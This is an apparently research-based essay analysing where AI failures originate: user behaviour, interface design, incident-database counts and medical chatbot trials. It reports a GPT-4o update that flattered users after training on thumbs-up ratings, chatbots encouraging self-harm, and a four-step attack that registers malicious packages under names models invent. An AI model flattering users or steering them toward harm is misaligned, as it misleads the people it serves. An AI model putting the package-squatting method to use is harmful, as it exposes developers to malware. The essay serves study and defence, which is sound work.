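A chatbot gives better answers when it has more context, so employees have a reason to paste in contracts, source code or patients' notes. The chat window also looks private, but the provider may store the text and, on some consumer accounts, use it for training. In 2023 Samsung restricted chatbot use after engineers entered confidential source code into ChatGPT. The engineers disclosed the data themselves, whereas in an attack like EchoLeak the employee only asks an ordinary question.

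Interface design can affect what users disclose. In 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box that allowed search engines to list it. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such conversations through Google, some of them about very personal matters. OpenAI quickly removed the option, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Although the users had ticked the box themselves, removing it prevented further disclosures of this kind without any change to the users or the model.

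Nobody has a good estimate of how often employees disclose confidential data to chatbots. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell monitoring software and benefit if the problem looks large. A ban may also hide the behaviour by moving it to personal accounts, especially if the employer offers no approved alternative.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Xu and colleagues argue that product design encourages this. Chatbots remember personal details, mirror the user's feelings, speak about their own states in the first person and are always available. The harm may come from a long series of conversations in which every reply is reasonable. For example, someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort every evening may gradually stop calling friends, even though the chatbot never told them to.

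This makes emotional reliance hard to detect with tests that examine one answer at a time. It is also hard to prevent with a general ban on warm language. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated people and eased suicidal thoughts among some students. They also argue that a colder chatbot can cause harm, for instance to someone whose distress comes partly from not being believed. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how common either outcome is.

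Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The comparison between text and voice gives stronger evidence because it was randomised. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. The effect of the chatbot's design therefore depended on how much people used it, and it would be misleading to attribute emotional reliance to design or use alone.

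### Installing software packages that a model made up

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and the registries do not review first-time uploads. If a model invents the name of a package, an attack can proceed as follows:

1. An attacker asks a model many programming questions and collects the names of packages that don't exist.
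2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model suggests the same name.
4. The developer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In these runs, 43% of the invented names came up every time and 39% never came up again. An attacker can therefore find names that a model will probably suggest to other people.

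Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models and found that they invented package names at rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model, did no worse than the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in the original study no longer holds for leading models. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package published under any of those names could affect customers of several AI companies.

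Attackers don't seem to have exploited this widely. Within about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names became real packages, and Churilov could link only one of them to malware. If 4% of package suggestions are invented, 1.1% of those names become real packages, and models suggest these names as often as other invented ones, then about one suggestion in 2,300 leads to such a package. The risk could be higher, because a determined attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malware.

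Developers do install packages whose names AI models have invented. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under a name that models kept suggesting, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 developers installed it.

The technological origin is the model's tendency to invent package names, and the behavioural origin is that developers install packages without verifying them. Checking only that a package exists doesn't protect developers, because a nonexistent package fails to install anyway, and one uploaded by an attacker passes the check. Developers would have to look at who published the package, how old it is and what it contains. A coding tool could do some of this automatically, for example by holding back packages that are only a few days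 old. This would protect a hurried developer even if the model kept inventing names.

### How users' ratings made a model flatter them

User behaviour can also change the model itself. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

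An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training now favours flattery even though users rate both answers the same as before.

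OpenAI had made several changes at once and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the size of that effect is unknown. Before the release, comparisons with small groups of users looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

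People who click "thumbs up" on a pleasant answer are using the button as intended. The weakness arose because OpenAI treated these clicks as a measure of quality. Training made the tendency to please part of the model, so it also affected people who had never rated anything. An investigator who saw only the finished model would find a technological flaw and would need the training records to discover that user behaviour had contributed to it. Telling people to rate more carefully would be a poor remedy, because OpenAI can change how much the ratings count.

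### Whether deliberate misuse is a vulnerability

A person who uses an AI system to do harm is a threat, just as the fraudster who writes to a company's mailbox is. Any weakness in the system that helps them succeed is a vulnerability. If a criminal gets past a model's restrictions with a jailbreak, the weakness is in those restrictions. If an employee steals customer records through an agent with access to the whole database, the weakness is that the agent has more access than it needs.

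Misuse is harder to classify when it doesn't involve tricking the model. Someone can ask for a polite payment reminder and send it to people who owe nothing. The model has worked as intended, and neither the request nor the answer reveals the fraud. If we counted the ability to write convincing letters for strangers as a vulnerability because it can lead to harm, every useful writing tool would be vulnerable, and the label would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

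It makes more sense to say that misuse reveals a vulnerability when a workable safeguard would have prevented it without blocking much legitimate use. No filter can recognise one false payment reminder, but a provider may be able to notice an account that produces 10,000 of them. This standard depends on what is possible at the time, so as monitoring becomes cheaper, a provider without it has a vulnerability that it might not have had before.

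Misuse should also be recorded separately from vulnerabilities that come from user behaviour. A fraudster and a tired reviewer are both users, but the provider should try to stop the fraudster and help the reviewer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases. Its 487 records include 110 attacks or attempted attacks observed in real use and 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered.

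### When "user error" is a reasonable response to bad design

Anne Adams and Angela Sasse of University College London challenged the idea of user error in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). To find out why employees broke their employers' password rules, they collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people. Many employees had several passwords and had to change them often. They coped by writing passwords down or using a series such as "name1", "name2" and "name3", so the rules often reduced security. Security departments also told employees little about the threats, so employees had to guess what needed protection.

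Adams and Sasse concluded that people often behave insecurely because security measures don't fit their work. The same reasoning applies to approving an agent's requests. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and needs 20 seconds to read each one properly. Careful review would take 67 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause damage that takes the developer ten hours to repair, reading a request saves only 3.6 seconds on average, so approving requests without reading them is a sensible use of the developer's time.

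If the command can also destroy customers' data, and the total damage is worth 100 hours of work, careful reading saves 36 seconds per request and is worthwhile for everyone combined. The developer still bears only ten of those hours, so the problem of externalities appears again inside a single company.

The objection has limits. Looking up a court decision takes a few minutes, and lawyers have a professional duty to know what they cite. A lawyer who understands that a chatbot can invent cases and still doesn't check can't put much of the blame on the interface. Some OpenClaw owners may also have put their agents on the internet on purpose, despite the documentation. But Adams and Sasse give a good reason to examine the design before concluding that the user was at fault, as people easily do after an accident.

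### Changing the interface while the users stay the same

If bad design produces a behaviour, a better design should change it. An investigator can test this by keeping the users and their task the same, changing the interface, and seeing whether they behave differently. If they do, the old interface contributed to the vulnerability. Otherwise, the investigator should look more closely at the users' knowledge, workload or incentives. The best version of this test assigns similar people to the two interfaces at random, because people who choose a safer interface may already be more careful.

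*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a green, amber or red light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

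The physicians had similar training and received the same wrong advice, so the display must have contributed to the difference. But besides attracting attention, the lights gave the physicians new information, because they were based on ratings by three other language models. The lights may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make it too, and the light may be green despite the error.

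Other experiments also suggest that both the interface and users' attitudes affect whether people catch an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists relied on a model's advice more appropriately when it came with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format more familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

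The test can be adapted to each of the five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Change to the interface | Result that would point to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting output unchecked | Mark doubtful answers and make them easy to correct | People catch more planted errors |
| Approving by habit | Ask only about rare and risky commands | People refuse more of the dangerous ones |
| Giving too much access | Start with local access only and explain each extension | Fewer installations are open to the internet |
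| Disclosing confidential data | Warn before text leaves the organisation, and offer an approved tool | People paste in fewer confidential documents |
| Emotional reliance | Reduce memory or suggest breaks | People depend less on the chatbot without feeling worse |

If people behave differently with a new interface, that doesn't prove the old interface was the only source of their errors. Training users might have reduced the same errors, and a more reliable model would have produced fewer of them. Comparing different users on the same interface can show whether skill or experience also matters. The 2025 trial in Pakistan can't be used to test this, because all of its doctors had taken the course.

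The test also has to run long enough for habits to form. A new warning may work well on the first day because it is unfamiliar. If Anthropic's vendor had stopped each session after a few requests, it would have found that about 17% of testers refused the dangerous command and missed the fall to 5%.

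## Counting origins in incident databases

An interface experiment can show where one weakness comes from, but not how common each origin is, so researchers count cases in public archives of AI incidents. The results depend heavily on which events the archives include and which set of labels the researchers choose.

### How an event becomes a data point

Three archives supply most of the data. People select and review the entries in the AI Incident Database and in the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms and automation. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically groups news articles about the same event, and it includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. Automated collection finds many more events. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three archives, removed hazards and duplicates, and were left with 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came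 only from the OECD's monitor.

An incident often has several reports. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to figures cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. A single entry can also cover thousands of people. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the same database for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few entries summarised many conversations.

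Researchers code an incident by reading the reports and choosing labels from a codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Two people usually work separately and then compare their choices. The reports often lack facts the coders need. In one case, a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, and the coders could not tell whether this had been the wrong decision. They assumed it had been and coded the incident as a serious harm.

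### Two large counts

That case comes from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, in which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the two archives that people review by hand. For each incident, they recorded every failure mode that applied from a list of 14, divided into four groups. Failures related to use appeared in 301 incidents (60%), failures of development and evaluation in 118, failures of design in 112 and failures of release in 9. Malicious use, one of the failures related to use, appeared in 198 incidents, many of which involved deepfakes for scams, political deception or fake pornography.

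Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents that harmed a child or plausibly could have, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They assigned each incident a single primary failure, the one most directly involved in the harm. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to deployment, organisation and context, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's behaviour and 59 to privacy and data handling.

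The largest category, with 398 incidents, was "contextual norms violation", meaning that someone introduced a system where it broke expectations about safety or age. For example, Snap put a chatbot into an app with many young users, and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Li and colleagues have a category with nearly the same name, "failure to comply with contextual norms", but they use it for models that disappoint users, for instance by producing gibberish, and class it as a development failure. Merging the two data sets by label would therefore put Snap's product decision in the same category as a malfunctioning model.

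### Sorting the labels into three origins

The table below shows one reasonable way to sort the two studies' labels into technological, socioeconomic and behavioural origins, though neither study was designed to separate them. Malicious use has its own row because it is a threat rather than a behavioural vulnerability.

| Origin | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | 151: made-up answers, other model failures, poor training data | 255: model behaviour, privacy and data handling |
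| Socioeconomic | 98: problematic data collection, resource demands, release failures | 633: contextual norms, breaches of rules, inadequate oversight |
| Behavioural | 110: undisclosed, improper or contested use | 215: overreliance, undisclosed or out-of-scope use |
| Malicious use | 198 | 228 |
| Total | 557 labels on 499 incidents | 1,331 labels on 1,331 incidents |

The shares change considerably if malicious use is left out instead of being added to behaviour.

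| Origin | Li, all labels | Li, without malicious use | Jiao, all labels | Jiao, without malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | 27% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
| Socioeconomic | 18% | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| Behavioural | 55% | 31% | 33% | 19% |

In the data from Li and colleagues, behaviour is the most common origin by a wide margin if it includes malicious use, but technology is the most common if it doesn't. A government that saw only the first result might spend its money on teaching people to use AI responsibly. That would help a lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citations, but would not stop someone who makes deepfakes to defraud people.

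The results also depend on which systems a study covers. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues contrast this with their own result and attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to imitate people. This is plausible, but the earlier study also used language models to classify the incidents, so the method may account for part of the difference.

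Some labels could reasonably fit under a different origin. The largest socioeconomic item from Li and colleagues is problematic data collection, with 86 incidents, many of which concern developers who took text or images without consent. This looks like a business decision, but data is also part of the technology. Moving those 86 labels to the technological row would cut the socioeconomic share without malicious use from 27% to 3%. Treating Jiao and colleagues' contextual norms as user behaviour would cut the socioeconomic share of their data from 57% to 21%. One of their labels, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", combines two origins.

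### One label or several

A rule that allows only one label hides the combinations of causes behind many incidents. When a false citation reached a court, Li and colleagues could record both the model's made-up answer and improper use by the person who didn't check it, but Jiao and colleagues would have had to pick one.

Even so, few incidents in Li and colleagues' data belong to more than one of the four groups. The group totals add up to 540 for 499 incidents, so if every incident has at least one label, at most 41 can belong to several groups. If the researchers had allowed only one group per incident, use would have accounted for between 52% and 60% of incidents. Allowing several labels therefore made less difference than the treatment of malicious use. But coders asked for the most direct failure will seldom list many. Pittaras and McGregor, who asked for all likely technical causes,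 assigned almost four per incident.

Three cases that Jiao and colleagues describe in detail show what a single label can leave out.

| Incident | Primary failure | Other failure, not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images of classmates | Malicious use | Anyone could use the tool on pictures of identifiable children |
| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot | Overreliance or misleading design | The product did not direct him to help when he mentioned self-harm |
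| A school's weapon detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed a pupil | Unreliable model | Nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded |

In all three cases, the uncounted failure involved a decision by a company or an institution. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such failures go uncounted. But if this is common, the official count for organisations is too low, even though deployment and organisation is already the largest group.

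### How far two coders agree

Different people may label the same incident differently, so good studies measure how often this happens. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when a label is rare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies organisations' responses to incidents, compares two sets of labels for 300 items. For a category about company boards, the two sets matched on 97.7% of items, but nearly all of these items lacked the label in both sets. The label appeared in at least one set for 17 items, and in both sets for only 10 of them.

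Researchers therefore correct for chance. Jiao and colleagues used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often the coders chose different labels. Expected disagreement is how often their labels would differ if randomly shuffled among the incidents. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The board category scores only 0.73 on Cohen's κ, a similar measure for two coders.

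Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents. Their α for failure modes was 0.67, which means they disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. If they used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, chance would have produced disagreement on roughly 82% of incidents, and they actually disagreed on about 27%, or about 40 of the 150.

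Under Krippendorff's convention, an α above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues accordingly call their findings on failure modes provisional. Their data support the tentative conclusion that deployment failures (779) outnumber model failures (196), since other coders would have to move 292 incidents, or 22% of the total, from the first group to the second to close the gap. The counts for malicious use (228) and breaches of rules (227) are too close to establish which is more common.

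The coders had most trouble telling contextual norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Contextual norms and breaches of rules belong to the same group, so confusing them barely affects the figure of 779. Confusing improper use with malicious use affects how many incidents drop out when someone excludes malicious use.

Coders who share a codebook also share its gaps, so high agreement between them does not prove that their labels are right. Allmendinger and colleagues had one Claude model label every incident and a second, smaller one label a 10% sample. The two models agreed closely on the type of risk (κ of 0.88 to 0.90), but this alone would be weak evidence because models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes. A comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents (κ of 0.92 across all labels) is more convincing. But news stories usually make the type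 of harm plain and often leave its cause unclear. Jiao and colleagues likewise agreed more on harms (0.73) than on failures.

### Why economic causes hardly appear

Li and colleagues recorded the "technical or user issue that most proximally contributed to the harm", so a low count of economic causes does not show that such causes are rare. A small safety budget is neither a technical nor a user issue, and it is rarely the last thing to go wrong. Even if rushed launches had contributed to all 499 incidents, the counts could be the same.

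The socioeconomic rows in the recoding do not solve this problem. They cover events such as taking data without consent or breaking a rule on children's privacy, which may have had economic causes, but none of the labels records whether a competitor, a deadline or a lack of money was the reason. Jiao and colleagues do allow for organisational failures, but they did not record who built or deployed each system, so their data cannot show whether poorer or more hurried organisations had more incidents.

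A codebook that covers organisational causes more fully produces a very different result. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, all taken from the AIAAIC Repository. The two coders could assign several causes to each incident. They found organisational causes in 58% of incidents, human causes in 34%, technical causes in 12%, developers' decisions in 5% and governmental causes in 4%. They had no information about the cause in 7% of incidents.

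In all three studies, the largest group covers about three-fifths of the incidents, but that group is use for Li and colleagues, deployment and context for Jiao and colleagues, and organisations in the study of 202 incidents. Part of the difference comes from the choice of incidents. Lack of consent was the leading organisational cause in the study of 202 incidents, and in a privacy case that is often the violation itself. The categories also affect the result. The "human" causes include the public's distrust of AI, as when more than 56,000 parents opposed AI textbooks in South Korea. Such distrust may explain a controversy but not a weakness in the textbooks.

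Even this codebook mostly records what an organisation failed to do, not why. One of its examples is a company that compromised security by rushing a product to launch. The coders filed it under "lack of data protection", so the rushed launch does not appear in the totals.

Adding a code for economic pressure would only partly help. Coders working from news reports would often have to guess, and they could tick "competition" for almost every company.

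### What never reaches a database

News-based archives contain mostly events that journalists found worth reporting. Mengesha and colleagues note that such archives favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. This can distort the share of incidents attributed to each origin. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals use deepfakes for fraud and 1,000 employees act on a chatbot's false answer. If the press reports one fraud in 10 but only one mistake in 200, the archive will contain 100 frauds and 5 mistakes. Malicious use will then make up 95% of the entries but only half of the real cases.

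Employees may also hide their use of AI, and companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in testing. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of incidents. In the study of 202 incidents, most disclosures also came from outside the companies that built or used the systems, and victims and the general public were the largest group of sources.

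Slow harms are hard to record because they have no clear date. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Gradual emotional reliance on a chatbot does not produce such an event. Li and colleagues recorded one case of over-reliance and one of addiction among their 499 incidents. Jiao and colleagues recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use among children. This may be because they also covered social media recommendation systems and because parents and regulators have taken companies to court. Jiao and colleagues still expect their data to understate slow harms.

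The best evidence about causes is often in records that companies keep to themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly contain high-level information. They can rarely show, for example, whether a model became biased because the people who rated its answers had poor instructions. Companies do keep detailed records of failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Few such incidents are likely to become news. The EU requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish the reports.

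Specialised databases have different gaps. In the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, 285 of the 487 records concern flaws that someone reported responsibly or demonstrated in research, and only five of those 285 involved real harm. Failures without an attacker make up 19% of all records but 47% of the 184 records with real harm. Counting every record therefore makes attacks seem to matter far more than accidents, although the two are about equally common among records with real harm.

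A few sources also strongly influence the registry. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, 24% involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. They do not report a measure of agreement between reviewers, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

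The registry has gaps in its evidence about causes. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources did not reveal how any safeguards had performed. The registry separates out 36 cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Because it excludes deepfakes, most jailbreaks and disputes over training data, its counts are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues intend the registry mainly as a source of realistic test cases, which does not require a complete count.

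None of the four data sets records how much people used the systems, so a rise in reported incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists pay more attention. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, and not giving a trend when the evidence is too poor.

### A checklist for reading a count

- **Unit:** Check whether the count refers to news reports, incidents, labels or people. Percentages of labels and percentages of incidents are not interchangeable.
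- **Selection:** Find out which archives the researchers used, what they excluded, and whether a few products or publishers supplied most of the cases.
- **Actual harm:** Separate harm that occurred from near misses, demonstrations and worst-case assumptions.
- **Available labels:** Read the codebook before the results. If it has no label for deadlines, budgets or competition, treat their absence from the results as missing data.
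- **Coding rule:** See whether coders recorded the most direct failure or every contributing factor, and how many labels they could use.
- **Malicious use:** Recalculate the shares without it, especially before blaming ordinary users.
- **Borderline labels:** Move the largest doubtful category to another origin. If the ranking changes, the data doesn't support a ranking.
- **Agreement:** Look for a measure that corrects for chance, taken before the coders discussed their answers. With an α near 0.67, rely only on large differences.
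- **Unknown causes:** Check how many incidents had no known cause, and whether the researchers left them out of the percentages.
- **Exposure:** Do not treat a share of incidents as a risk per user or a trend in safety unless the researchers also estimated how much people used the systems.

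## Using experiments and comparisons to separate the origins

Unlike incident counts, an experiment can show whether a better model or better-trained users would have prevented a failure, if researchers change one possible origin and keep the others the same. The trial that gave physicians the same advice with and without coloured warning lights did this. Incentives are harder to change on purpose because researchers can't randomly decide which companies are held responsible for their mistakes, so they look for laws that have had a similar effect.

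### Where the right diagnosis gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues used this approach to test chatbots as medical advisers. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

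The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

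| Model | Model alone | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Below 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, performance fell by 29 percentage points when a person described the scenario, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the person's answer.

Both the user and the model contributed to the loss during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, users left necessary information out of their first message. Seven of these users supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek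 emergency care. The first user left out a crucial fact, but the model also gave its advice without asking about it, and a doctor would have asked. Other errors came more clearly from the models. In two conversations, the model's first suggestion was right, but it added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

The loss between the conversation and the final answer seems to come partly from the models' suggestions, most of which were irrelevant. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring also explains part of the loss, because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer, which favoured the models' longer lists.

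The control group helps to rule out the simpler explanation that lay people can't diagnose themselves. Its members had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, although the groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care. Which of the three models people used made little difference to their success. But all three models could already identify the relevant conditions when tested alone, so the trial can't show how much a model that asks better questions would help.

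### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another model play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. For all three models, the researchers found no relationship between how well simulated patients and real people named conditions in each scenario.

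Exam questions were not a much better guide. The researchers selected 236 questions from a standard medical test about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Testing a chatbot only with exams and simulated patients therefore misses much of the behaviour that caused the failures in this trial.

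### What newer models change

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. One member of the team replies in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems used for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) provide more specific evidence about whether newer models ask enough questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, they tested three models in July 2026, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model received the same scripted patient messages twice, once without and once with an instruction to ask a few important questions before giving advice. The models recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12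 conversations without the instruction, and in none of the conversations with it.

The patient's messages were identical, so the difference must come from the system. Part of the loss that Bean and colleagues found during conversations therefore probably also comes from the system, and a provider could reduce it without retraining the model. But the instruction only partly helped. In one case, a patient who wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. Only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply with the instruction, and none did without it. The experiment had four cases, one run of each and no real patients, so it can't show how much better people would do with the instruction.

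A more recent trial should make it easier to see how a chatbot affects people's own judgement. According to the listing on Syfrah, lay people each read one of 48 health scenarios and make a first guess, then revise it with the help of either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two answers can show whether using the chatbot corrects people's mistakes or leads them to abandon right answers. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 experienced physicians on the same scenarios.

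Studies without a comparison group can't separate the origins in this way, even if they are more realistic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a single-hospital study funded by Google's parent company. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, but the result could be due to the model, the patients or the supervising physicians, and the study had no comparison group in which one of these was missing.

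### When the test produces the failure

The format of a test can also affect the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 scenarios, each in 16 variations. The chatbot had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask any questions first. It recommended too low a level of care in 52% of emergencies.

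Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of this result came from the format. In March, they reported that models did better with messages like those a patient would write, and concluded that the format, not the models' ability, was to blame. They later tested six models on the original 60 scenarios and found a more complicated pattern. By October, they had narrowed their claim and added "only" to the title.

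In the later test, the researchers varied whether the scenario used the original wording or a patient's own words, and whether the model answered with a letter or in free text. Two other models converted the free-text answers into letters. The table shows how often the tested models chose an acceptable level of care.

| Wording of the scenario | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
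| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Switching from letter answers to free text lowered the score by 1.2 points with the original wording, and switching to the patient's words raised it by 2.6 points when the model answered with a letter. Making both changes lowered the score by 3.1 points, although the separate effects add up to a gain of 1.4. An experiment that changed only one thing at a time would have missed this combined effect.

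The format mattered much more in the four scenarios that Ramaswamy and colleagues had counted as clear emergencies. The six models recommended too little care in 17% of cases with the original format, 50% when the prompts used patients' words and the models answered in free text, and 21% when they answered the same prompts with a letter. In every free-text "failure", the model advised seeing a doctor soon. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't measure them. The judging models had to reduce this plan to a letter and often chose C, meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. In real use, the patient could have replied with the glucose reading.

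The 52% figure also depends heavily on a few cases. Of the 33 answers behind it, 28 concerned two versions of the same asthma scenario, and a doctor who reviewed the test did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

These results do not show that the models are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues generated new answers for each format, so the format may have changed a model's advice as well as its score. They also tested the models directly, not ChatGPT Health itself. Still, an investigator comparing a model alone with the same model in use should ask for the same kind of answer in both cases, as Bean and colleagues did. Otherwise, the test may cause part of the difference that seems to come from users.

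### Dividing the credit between two fixes

If two changes influence each other's effects, it isn't obvious how much of an improvement to attribute to each. Suppose users of a chatbot reach a wrong conclusion in 20% of cases. The provider could fix the model, the organisation that uses it could train its staff, or both could act. A trial with four groups might produce the following invented failure rates.

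| | Users not trained | Users trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 10% |
| Fixed model | 12% | 4% |

Together, the two fixes prevent 16 percentage points of failure. If the provider fixes the model first, the failure rate falls by 8 points, and training then removes another 8. If training comes first, it removes 10 points and leaves only 6 for the model. One solution is to average over the two orders:

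credit for the model = (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points

credit for the users = (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 points

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The two credits always add up to the whole improvement, and neither credit depends on which fix is counted first. The remaining 4% of failures have causes that neither fix removes.

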